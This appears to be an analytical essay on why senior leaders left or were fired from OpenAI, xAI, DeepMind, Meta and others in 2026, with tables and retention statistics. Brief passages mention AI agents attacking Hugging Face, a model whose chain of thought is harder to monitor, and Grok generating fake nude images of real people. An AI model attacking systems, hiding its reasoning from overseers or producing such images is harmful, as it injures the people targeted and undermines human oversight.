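In early January 2026, OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode", after she had taken a leave of absence. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, according to *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026). She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

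This reason for dismissal is harder to test than a leak because the alleged misconduct was unrelated to safety and a colleague, rather than the company, made the accusation. It would be a pretext if OpenAI would have rejected the complaint, or punished the executive less severely, had she supported adult mode. That is possible, but the published accounts don't report when the colleague complained, what he alleged, or whether anyone investigated. If he complained before she first objected to adult mode, retaliation would be much less likely. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence either way, because an employer with a strong case would also have reason to protect the complainant's privacy.

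Landymore hints that the accusation may be connected with a mentoring programme for women that Beiermeister had started at OpenAI, but he offers no evidence. A more useful lead comes from Thubron, who reports that OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked the company to reconsider the release. If executives who shared Beiermeister's doubts kept their jobs, her opposition alone probably wasn't enough to get her dismissed.

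### The 2026 leak investigation

OpenAI questioned Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in September 2026 and fired them on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni were individual researchers. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), so she was at most a borderline senior leader.

The earlier disagreement was about whether people would still be able to monitor how AI models reason. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which staff can read for signs of misbehaviour. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, described a campaign inside OpenAI that summer against designs that would hide more of these steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs.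 Balesni circulated it at OpenAI, helped write a similar one, and discussed the second proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He said that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about the second proposal and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak was in a separate argument about METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He was the technical contact for the investigation and complained that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the head of safety and research, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

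On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Eight days later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI, among other things, why it had deployed a model it knew was harder to monitor. OpenAI therefore had good reason to look for the leaker. Investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing the information on. They called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set their messages to disappear.

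OpenAI has given only general reasons for firing the three researchers. In a public statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it cited "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. It denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns. It also told NPR that they had violated policies more than once (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

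The researchers described narrower reasons. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said his dismissal was about how he communicated with METR, and that "nothing was put in writing". Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and had immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI replied that the access itself wasn't the problem, and that using Signal was unapproved but not the only reason for the firings. All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article.

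An honest search for the leaker could have led to the same three people, though it looks suspicious that all of them were critics. Once investigators suspected Greenblatt, they would naturally question the people who talked to him, who were likely to share his worries. Open disagreement also can't have been enough to get someone fired. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni counted 394 OpenAI employees who had signed a petition to slow down AI development, and OpenAI plainly didn't dismiss most of them.

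The other employees whom investigators questioned would make a better comparison. If some of them also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why it treated them differently. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The lack of written reasons counts somewhat against OpenAI, because it could have given the three a confidential explanation. But its lawyers may have advised against doing so.

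The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut off METR. So far it hasn't, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, including Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The agreements make it less likely that OpenAI fired the three to end outside oversight, though the publicity may have made it harder for OpenAI to back out.

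On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted answers by 13 November, but neither a reply nor a lawsuit by the three researchers seems to have become public. California sued OpenAI in November, but the introduction to the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about attacks by the company's agents and doesn't mention the firings.

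We can't infer much from the lack of a lawsuit about whether the researchers are right. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the state's AI whistleblower law narrowed who is eligible for protection. An employee with a real grievance may therefore have no claim under the law.

The firings could also affect who leaves next. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. David Robinson's resignation essay appeared two days after the firings, although his complaints about OpenAI had begun earlier.

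### Launches, papers and secrets

| Person | Senior leader? | Earlier dispute | Company's ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Yes | Publication of a critical paper | Resignation, brought forward over an email |
| Margaret Mitchell | Yes | The same paper and Google's treatment of Gebru | Moving confidential files |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | No | Protection against spies | Leaking |
| Ryan Beiermeister | Yes | Adult mode and child safety | Sex discrimination |
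| Tomek Korbak | No | Hidden reasoning; METR's access | Mishandling information |
| Mikita Balesni | No | Hidden reasoning | Mishandling information |
| Jasmine Wang | Borderline | Pace of AI development | Mishandling information |

Only Beiermeister's dispute was about a product launch. She objected to offering the product at all, so a few more months of testing might not have satisfied her. OpenAI may still have wanted the launch for revenue, given its losses.

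In most of the other cases, the argument was about what employees could publish or tell outsiders. Competition also matters in these cases, mainly because it makes companies more secretive. OpenAI wanted to keep its model designs from rivals, and people who thought outsiders should examine them were bound to clash with that policy, even if no release date was at stake.

The House Democrats' letter contains a clearer example of release pressure. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives defended the quick pace of testing as necessary to keep the releases on schedule. Constantin's account of the letter doesn't identify the employees or indicate that either lost their job.

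## Senior departures from OpenAI in 2026, counted together

The famous cases can't be used to estimate how often senior people leave over safety, because they omit most of the leaders who left quietly. Counting every senior departure from one company in one year avoids much of this problem. OpenAI in 2026 is a good choice because journalists were already keeping lists. By late August, more than a dozen of its leaders had left, according to *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026), an article on the French news site 24matins.

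### Who is on the list

The table below includes anyone who left OpenAI between January and November 2026 after serving as a vice-president, an executive or the head of a team or major project. It also includes leaders who became part-time advisers, because they gave up their posts, but not those who moved to another full-time job at OpenAI.

This rule leaves out individual researchers such as Zoë Hitzig, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It also leaves out Clive Chan, an early member of OpenAI's chip project. 凤凰网's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese article from mid-July, lists him among 11 or more people who had left since April. Some decisions were harder. The table includes David Robinson, whose exact rank is unclear, and Aleksander Madry and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety work earlier but may not have headed a team when they left. It doesn't include Jasmine Wang, who co-led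 OpenAI's work on safety cases. Adding her would increase the number of disputed dismissals by one.

The total is higher than other tallies. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* cites a Business Insider count of 13 senior exits by 21 August. The table has about 21 by that date, probably because it includes more project heads and junior vice-presidents. It probably still misses people who left between January and March. In February, Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT focus triggers exit of senior-level employees* (2026) described several senior people leaving because OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term research, but Jerry Tworek is the only person in the table who left that winter for that reason.

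A few dates needed clarifying. Fidji Simo, Altman's second-in-command, went on medical leave in April but kept her job until July. Brad Lightcap stopped being chief operating officer in April and left the company in August, so he counts once, under August. 乐天 (2026), in *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟*, wrote that Denise Dresser had been chief operating officer for four months when she left, but according to an April memo described in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, she took on most of Lightcap's duties while remaining chief revenue officer. Chloé Bakalar had already left when the Financial Times reported her exit on 10 August, and the exact date doesn't seem to be public.

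| Leaver and post | Month | Leaver's stated reason | Reason from the company or press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Tworek, vice-president of research | January | Research that was hard to do at OpenAI | Priority given to ChatGPT |
| Ryan Beiermeister, vice-president for product policy | January | None; OpenAI dismissed her | Sex discrimination, which she denies |
| Hannah Wong, chief communications officer | Early 2026 | None reported | None reported |
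| Kate Rouch, chief marketing officer | April | Recovery from cancer | Health |
| Joanne Jang, head of OpenAI Labs | April | None reported | Cuts to hardware work |
| Peter Hoeschele, Stargate data centres | April | None reported | Stalled building projects; hired by Meta |
| Shameez Hemani, Stargate data centres | April | None reported | Stalled building projects; hired by Meta |
| Anuj Saharan, Stargate data centres | April | None reported | Stalled building projects; hired by Meta |
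| Kevin Weil, head of OpenAI for Science | April | OpenAI was breaking up his unit | A single business and product strategy |
| Bill Peebles, head of Sora | April | Hinted at too narrow a focus | Closure of Sora |
| Srinivas Narayanan, technology chief for business applications | April | Family | None reported |
| Aleksander Madry, former safety head | May | Building new uses of AI | None reported |
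| Barret Zoph, head of enterprise sales | June | None reported | None reported |
| Fidji Simo, chief executive of AGI deployment | July | Chronic illness | Health |
| Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | July | None reported | Reorganisation |
| Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | July | Safety work outside a leading lab | None reported |
| Sandhini Agarwal, former leader of safety teams | July | None reported | None reported |
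| Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | By August | None reported | None reported |
| Brad Lightcap, head of special projects | August | Starting something new | New leadership before the listing |
| Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | August | None reported | A change in how OpenAI sells AI |
| Kaylin Voss, vice-president of sales, Americas | August | None reported | None reported |
| Chris Malone, head of data centres | August | None reported | Reorganisation |
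| David Robinson, lead author of launch safety reports | Autumn | Pace of launches; company culture | None reported |
| Sachin Katti, head of computing infrastructure | November | Building something new | None reported |

### What the leavers said

| Stated reason | Number | Leavers |
|---|---|---|
| None reported | 12 | Wong, Jang, Hoeschele, Hemani, Saharan, Zoph, Heidecke, Agarwal, Bakalar, Dresser, Voss, Malone |
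| New work or a new venture | 3 | Madry, Lightcap, Katti |
| A closed project or limits on research | 3 | Tworek, Weil, Peebles |
| Health | 2 | Rouch, Simo |
| Family | 1 | Narayanan |
| Safety work outside a leading lab | 1 | Achiam |
| Safety disagreement | 1 | Robinson |
| Disputed dismissal | 1 | Beiermeister |

Half of the 24 people who left gave no reason that the press reported. Of the 11 whose reasons were reported, only Robinson described a safety disagreement, and nobody else complained about the pace of launches.

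The health reasons are the most convincing of the rest. Rouch wrote on LinkedIn that she was stepping down to focus on recovering from cancer and hoped to return in a different role. Simo has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, which affects heart rate, blood flow and energy. Doctors diagnosed it in 2019, years before she joined OpenAI. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it got worse during her three months of leave.

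Simo's work may still have contributed. In the April note to staff quoted by Axios, she said she had put off medical tests and new therapies the whole time she was at OpenAI to avoid missing a day, and that she had "pushed a little too far". If so, the demands of the job made an existing illness harder to manage. A company can lose an executive to commercial pressure in this way without any dispute over safety.

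Narayanan's reason is less certain. Mint's *Srinivas Narayanan, Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles* (2026) reports that he told colleagues he wanted time with his family. 凤凰网 instead reports that he connected his exit with OpenAI's recent and coming products, and that he used to report to Lightcap. He told OpenAI's leaders of his decision at the start of April, around the time Lightcap lost the chief operating officer's job. These accounts don't contradict each other, because he might well have chosen family when his boss moved on and the products he was working on were nearly finished.

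Lightcap, who had spent eight years at OpenAI, and Katti, who had spent much less, both gave the vaguest reason for leaving, "something new". Katti's exit doesn't look like a dismissal. He had taken over the group that included data centres only a few months earlier, and India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026) reports that he will stay on as an adviser. It is harder to tell whether Lightcap was dismissed, because he had already lost his main job.

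### The safety leaders who didn't explain

Based on stated reasons alone, safety disagreement accounts for 1 of the 24 departures, or 4%. The true share is probably higher. Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Bakalar had all led safety, alignment or ethics work, and none is reported as saying whether they disagreed with OpenAI about it.

The share stays at 4% if none of these four left over a safety disagreement, rises to 3 in 24 (about 13%) if two of them did, and rises to 5 in 24 (21%) if all four did. If we also assume that OpenAI fired Beiermeister for opposing "adult mode" and not for the misconduct it alleged, the total becomes 6 in 24, or 25%.

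So even a suspicious reader would put the share at about a quarter, though it could be higher. Nine leaders outside safety left without a reported reason, and one of them may have objected to a release, although no published account suggests it. Counting differently changes the result only a little. If ten more people left between January and March for unrelated reasons, the range would fall to between 3% and 18%. The three Stargate leaders all went to Meta, and Voss resigned a week after Dresser, her former boss, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*. If we count each of these groups as one decision, there are 21 decisions and the range is 5% to 29%.

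Among the safety staff (Robinson and the four who didn't explain why they left), safety disagreement could account for between one and all five of the exits. The count is good evidence that most of OpenAI's senior turnover had other causes, but we can learn very little from it about why the company's safety leaders left.

Achiam said the most about his departure, which he announced in July after almost nine years at OpenAI. According to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026), he had been considering leaving for some time and thought he could pursue AI safety from outside a leading lab. 凤凰网 reports that in 2018 he clashed over safety with Elon Musk, then one of OpenAI's most important backers. Someone willing to do that would perhaps have mentioned a serious dispute with Altman, so his silence is weak evidence against one. Still, his explanation may be a polite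 way of saying that he could no longer pursue safety inside a leading lab.

Much less is known about the other three. Agarwal left in July, and Axios reports only that she had previously led safety teams. Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, and OpenAI made no public announcement (Fortune, 2026). She may have found that nobody listened to her, she may have disliked the job, or OpenAI may have decided it didn't need an ethics head. Heidecke had defended the testing schedule the year before.

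Nine leaders left OpenAI in two months, so something that isn't specific to safety probably contributed. Five of them, Simo, Lightcap, Dresser, Voss and Malone, left in July or August, and none of the five ran a safety team. The other four exits became public within about five weeks, and they could have shared a cause in OpenAI's decision, made just before, to put its safety teams under research.

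### Madry's return

Aleksander Madry's departure shows the risk of treating silence as a hidden protest. When he left in May, he wrote that AI would have one of its biggest effects on how companies make decisions and operate, and that he wanted to build what came next. La Nación (2026), which calls him OpenAI's former safety chief, said he gave little detail about his reasons. In September, he would have looked like a fifth safety leader to leave with a vague explanation.

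On 19 October Madry announced that he was returning to OpenAI. He said that when he left, he had thought making AI more useful mattered most, but "we've since entered a different regime of AI progress", and safety now had to be a central priority. Jakub Pachocki, a leading scientist at OpenAI, said he had asked Madry to come back and work with him on the pace of progress and what it meant for OpenAI and the industry.

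Madry probably didn't leave in May over a safety disagreement. If he had distrusted OpenAI on safety, he probably wouldn't have returned after the attack on Hugging Face, the firing of three safety researchers and Robinson's essay. He may have had private complaints that the company met, but neither side has suggested this. His case also shows that worry about safety can make leaders join a company as well as leave one.

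OpenAI had its own reasons to publicise Madry's return. It had lost several safety leaders since July, and Altman publicly thanked him for accepting the company's request. His return makes it harder to assume that all four unexplained safety exits were protests, so a share of around 13% seems a better guess than 21%, though one return doesn't show that the people who left were wrong about OpenAI.

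### Closed projects, a listing and Anthropic

Commercial strategy explains more of the departures than safety disagreement does, and there is better evidence for it. In March, Simo told staff that OpenAI would focus on its core business and not be "distracted by side quests". The company closed Sora, its video generator, that month. In April it ended OpenAI for Science as a separate unit and moved the roughly ten people behind Prism, a tool for researchers, to the team that makes Codex, its coding product. An OpenAI spokesperson said the changes were part of an effort to unify business and product strategy, Mint reported.

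Weil and Peebles, who had led these projects, announced on 17 April that they were leaving. Weil wrote that it was his last day "as OpenAI for Science is being decentralized into other research teams". Peebles didn't directly blame the closure of Sora, but he wrote in a farewell note quoted by The Indian Express (2026) that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term". He meant that a lab should keep exploring in many directions, which OpenAI had just decided to stop doing.

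Peebles and Weil each left within weeks of losing a project to a company decision whose date is known. We have no evidence as clear for any of the safety leaders who kept quiet. Peebles and Weil might have left anyway, since well-known AI researchers get plenty of offers, but losing a project is an obvious reason to accept one.

Several other departures are harder to classify. Joanne Jang's team worked partly on hardware, and 凤凰网 suggests that she left because Simo had made hardware a lower priority, but its article does not quote her. Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan led Stargate, OpenAI's huge data centre programme. Money was hard to raise, and OpenAI had shelved a British site and a later expansion of its Texas campus. Meta might take over the Texas expansion, so the three may simply have moved there to continue the work. Meta may also have offered them more money.

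OpenAI began to prefer leasing whole data centres to building them, which made Malone's job less important. Before he left in August, the company had made him report to a vice-president instead of Greg Brockman. It had also split up his responsibilities, which at least three people now share, TechRadar reported. Neither he nor OpenAI gave a reason for his departure. TechRadar noted that he was among the less senior people on the lists of departures, so at most other companies his exit would probably have gone unnoticed.

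Competition with Anthropic for business customers mattered more for departures among the sales staff. OpenAI hired Dresser, the former head of Slack, in December 2025 to expand its sales to companies. On 13 August she announced her departure, and OpenAI named Dali Rajic, the president of the security company Wiz, as her replacement. Brockman wrote that the way OpenAI deployed its technology was "changing rapidly" and that Rajic would turn what it had learned into "repeatable execution". A source told Axios that Brockman wanted leaders who could get OpenAI past Anthropic among business customers.

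Tworek, Weil and Peebles connected their exits with OpenAI's priorities, though Peebles only hinted at it. They make up 3 of 24, or 13%. Seven more lost a project or part of their job, or OpenAI replaced them: Jang, the three Stargate leaders, Malone, Lightcap and Dresser. Including them raises the total to 10 of 24, or 42%. The equivalent range for safety disagreement is 4% to 25%. The ranges overlap, so we can't conclude from the totals alone that strategy mattered more. But in most of the strategy cases we can identify a decision that affected the leader's work, while for the silent safety leaders we are mostly guessing from their job titles.

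OpenAI closed products that customers could already use and moved the people elsewhere because of competition and revenue, so most of this wasn't pressure to release products sooner. Competition and revenue can also shorten testing, but a video team can lose its funding without anyone skipping a safety check. In one case, the strategy led to the more cautious result. By mid-April, OpenAI had halted adult mode indefinitely along with other side projects, according to The Indian Express, about three months after dismissing Beiermeister, who had opposed the feature.

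The planned stock market listing is a weaker explanation. Nine leaders left in the two months after OpenAI's confidential filing in June, but eight others left in April, before the filing. Even then, Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) was already describing a possible listing that year. A company preparing to list has a reason to replace executives early, since shareholders dislike surprises afterwards, but it can also use the prospect of a big payout to keep them.

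Kevin McCormick, the founder of an AI start-up, told 乐天 that Dresser had probably forfeited a generous pay package by leaving after eight months, and that exits just before a listing were a huge warning sign. The lost money would suggest that she had a strong reason to leave only if she chose to go, and McCormick wasn't in a position to know whether she did or OpenAI pushed her out.

The chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had a serious dispute with Altman but stayed. She told colleagues that OpenAI wouldn't be ready to go public in 2026, and she worried about his plan to spend $600 billion over five years. Altman then began leaving her out of some financial discussions, according to 凤凰网's summary of reporting by The Information. In August she told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. By then, she was the only one of the four prominent women OpenAI had hired to build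 up its business who was still in her original role, according to Fortune's *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026). Her case shows that executives don't always leave when they lose influence over an important decision, and the same must be true of some safety leaders.

### Were they underperforming?

A more awkward explanation is that OpenAI was removing weak leaders. An unnamed source told Axios in August that people viewed the exits as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Companies almost never say this in public, so it may only come out through anonymous sources.

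But the claim comes from one source, and we don't know whether that person worked with anyone who left. The source also didn't say who had performed badly or by what measure. Anyone close to the remaining leadership would benefit from this account, because investors would rather hear that a company is replacing weak managers than losing good ones.

Dresser is the best fit. She ran sales while OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic. Her exit surprised some investors, 乐天 reported, but OpenAI had a successor ready and had evidently planned it. But only four months earlier, the company had given her most of Lightcap's duties, which would be odd if it considered her weak. Brockman publicly praised her work, though he would probably have done so either way.

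Poor performance doesn't explain many of the other departures. Rouch and Simo were ill, Meta hired the three Stargate leaders, and OpenAI asked Madry to come back. Lightcap had expanded the sales and customer staff from about 50 people to more than 700. He may have been less suited to the next stage, but it would be strange to call his eight years of work underperformance. Poor performance could have contributed to a few of the commercial departures, but there is no public evidence that it explains any of the safety ones.

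Brockman gave The Wall Street Journal another explanation, that because of the attention on OpenAI "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". That attention does make the list longer, as Malone's case shows, but it can't explain why a chief operating officer, a chief revenue officer and the company's second-in-command all left within about five weeks. Heavy turnover at OpenAI wasn't new, though. At least 12 senior executives had left in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*, before Simo closed the side projects and the company filed to go public.

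## Turnover compared across AI companies

OpenAI lost at least 24 senior leaders in the first eleven months of 2026, but that number is hard to interpret without comparable figures from its competitors. If release pressure and safety disagreements drive leaders out, companies with more of both should lose more leaders. This is hard to test because nobody publishes senior leadership turnover by company. The available figures cover either ordinary staff or founders, who are few but easy to count.

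### How long staff stay

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles, published the best-known retention rates. It found that Anthropic still employed 80% of its hires two years after they joined, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

The Anthropic employees covered by these rates joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) instead described them as rates for employees hired over the last two years, which would be a much worse measure because Anthropic was hiring fast and recent hires have had little time to leave. Anthropic had about 300 employees in December 2023 and around 3,000 by May 2026, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart published by The Information. So the two-point gap between Anthropic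 and DeepMind probably represents about six people at most, and the great majority of Anthropic's present staff joined after the period SignalFire studied.

SignalFire's ranking of AI companies by employee retention only partly fits the theory that safety disagreements and pressure to ship faster drive turnover. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, came first, and OpenAI, which has had the most public safety disputes, was 13 percentage points lower. But DeepMind did almost as well as Anthropic, and Meta came last with hardly any resignations over safety. Meta's rate is also a poor comparison because SignalFire had to use the whole company, as Meta's AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page. Meta laid off about 21,000 people in 2022 and 2023, and layoffs lower a retention rate just as resignations do. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

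SignalFire (2026) doesn't update the rates for individual AI companies. The newest comparison comes from Zeki Data, a British firm whose analysis covers 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in 2025 Anthropic gained 22 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, while OpenAI gained 5.7 and Meta gained 3. DeepMind's ratio of gains to losses fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

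These ratios exaggerate the differences, since a company that hires quickly gets a high ratio even if its people leave at an ordinary rate. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year. If 22 people joined for each one who left, there was a net gain of 21 people per departure, so about 7 left for every 100 there at the start of the year (152 divided by 21). For OpenAI, growth of 97% and a ratio of 5.7 give about 21 departures per 100 (97 divided by 4.7). These are only estimates, because the growth rates seem to be averages over several years while the ratios are for 2025. Still, OpenAI apparently lost its technical staff about three times as fast as Anthropic did, and SignalFire's older data also suggest a higher rate of departures at OpenAI.

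The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In August 2025, three months after ranking Meta last for retention, SignalFire reported that two engineers had joined Meta for each one who left. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) called Meta the best performer, with the caveat that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and young for a proper assessment of their retention.

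A bigger problem is that Zeki excludes managers and executives, and SignalFire doesn't separate them from everyone else. A company could keep its engineers while losing half its vice-presidents, and neither source would show it.

### Founders who stayed

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders still worked there after it went public in November 2026, according to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*. Elon Musk recruited eleven co-founders for xAI in 2023, and all had reportedly left by 28 March 2026 (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026).

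OpenAI is in between. Of the eleven people usually listed as its founders, only Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba remained after John Schulman left in August 2024, and none of them is among the 2026 departures. Elon Musk and several others had left by 2018, before OpenAI had a product to ship, so commercial pressure can't explain all of its departures.

| Company | Founders still there | Staff kept for two years | Joiners for each leaver |
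|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 of 7 (November 2026) | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Not counted | 78% | About 2 (mid-2026) |
| OpenAI | 3 of 11 (August 2024) | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | Not counted | 64% | 3 (2025) |
| xAI | 1 of 12, counting Musk (March 2026) | No figure | No figure |

These shares are hard to compare because the companies differ in age. OpenAI took almost nine years to lose eight founders, while xAI lost eleven in under three. Anthropic is about twice as old as xAI was when xAI's last co-founder left, so being young can't explain Anthropic's record.

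### xAI

xAI had plenty of release pressure. In February 2026, days after two more co-founders resigned, Musk told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He wrote on X that the company had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution" (The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). No other chief executive discussed here has connected speed and departures so openly. Musk did have a reason to present the exits as his own decision, since investors were about to value the company for a stock market listing and "we reorganised" sounds better than "they quit".

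Jimmy Ba's resignation from xAI, where he led research and safety, is the best example of a departure linked to release pressure. The Financial Times reported that he resigned after tensions over demands to improve the model's performance as Musk tried to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *Exodus grows as 2 co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign*. Ba didn't confirm this. In his farewell, he thanked Musk and said he would stay close "as a friend of the team".

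The other founders left for a mixture of reasons. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, wrote that Kyle Kosic had gone to OpenAI in 2024 and that Greg Yang had left for health reasons, but that the exact reasons for the latest exits were unclear. Tony Wu resigned just after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had spent weeks producing fake nude images of real people. The Decoder (2026) thought the scandal probably had nothing to do with his resignation, because his farewell thanked Musk and recalled the battles they had fought together. That is weak evidence, since many people write warm farewells to employers they are glad to leave. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported that Toby Pohlen left only weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent for office work.

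Only one founder in eleven, Igor Babuschkin, publicly mentioned safety as a reason for leaving xAI. He left in August 2025 and started a venture capital firm, saying he wanted to concentrate on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity", according to SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025). His statement describes the work he wanted to do next and doesn't accuse xAI, so it is at most an ambiguous sign of a safety disagreement.

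Less senior people were much harsher. One former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI in June 2026. He claims that the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety, and shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). These are allegations, and Kim was an engineer rather than a leader, but they make it harder to believe that nobody at xAI was concerned about safety.

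Selection also complicates the prediction that less careful companies lose more people over safety. A researcher who worries a lot about safety probably wouldn't join xAI, and a company with hardly any safety staff can't lose many of them. Companies that hire many worried people and then disappoint them should therefore have the most safety resignations, which may be why so many come from OpenAI.

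SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, and Wu and Ba left about a week later. The merger may have given the founders the money to leave. The Decoder noted that several of those who left were using money from it to start their own companies. The Next Web argued instead that xAI's problems must be organisational, since the founders left just as the company became rich.

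### Research direction at Google, Meta and Alibaba

Google DeepMind shows that commercial pressure can drive leadership turnover without a public fight over safety. In June 2026 it lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three other prominent researchers to found a start-up. The same afternoon Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day control and became its chairman.

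Five current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the exits, including cash offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. DeepMind had also reorganised itself around Gemini and made it harder to publish research. "Suddenly they were asked to build products for Google," a former engineer said of colleagues who had joined before 2023. Safety isn't among the reasons the article reports.

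Tracking DeepMind over time gives a better comparison than most because its location and much of its culture stay roughly constant. DeepMind was close to the top for retention when SignalFire measured it, but had the lowest ratio of the four companies by mid-2026. In between, it became more commercial and competitors began offering enormous pay packages. Either change could have caused the fall.

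Yann LeCun founded Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013 and became the company's chief AI scientist. In 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed developers, Meta reorganised its AI work around a new superintelligence group and put LeCun under Alexandr Wang, who ran the group. That November, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company that would build AI able to learn how the physical world works. He believes large language models, which Meta was investing heavily in, will never reach human-level intelligence.

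Concern that Meta was being reckless is among the least likely explanations for LeCun's exit. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) listed him among the scientists who thought fears of AI threatening humanity were overhyped. The reorganisation was a response to competition, so commercial pressure probably contributed to his exit by changing what Meta researched. More time before each launch wouldn't have kept him. After he left, several of the new group's expensive recruits soon moved on too, some to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

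In China, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, announced in March 2026 that he was stepping down. His farewell gave no reason, but press reports linked his departure to a reorganisation of his team. No public account of his exit seems to involve a safety dispute. Poor performance is also an unlikely explanation, since Qwen is one of the most widely used families of open models.

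Leaders also leave companies that have almost nothing to release. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded with a promise to shield its research from short-term commercial pressure, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. This suggests that release pressure is not the main reason leaders leave. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab lost four co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, said that being a co-founder was affecting her health, and The Information reported days later that she was returning to OpenAI, where she had led safety work.

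### Why Anthropic keeps its founders

Anthropic is the hardest case for the theory to explain. It has enormous computing bills, public shareholders and close competitors, so it must face plenty of pressure to release models. In February 2026 it also relaxed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The old version committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

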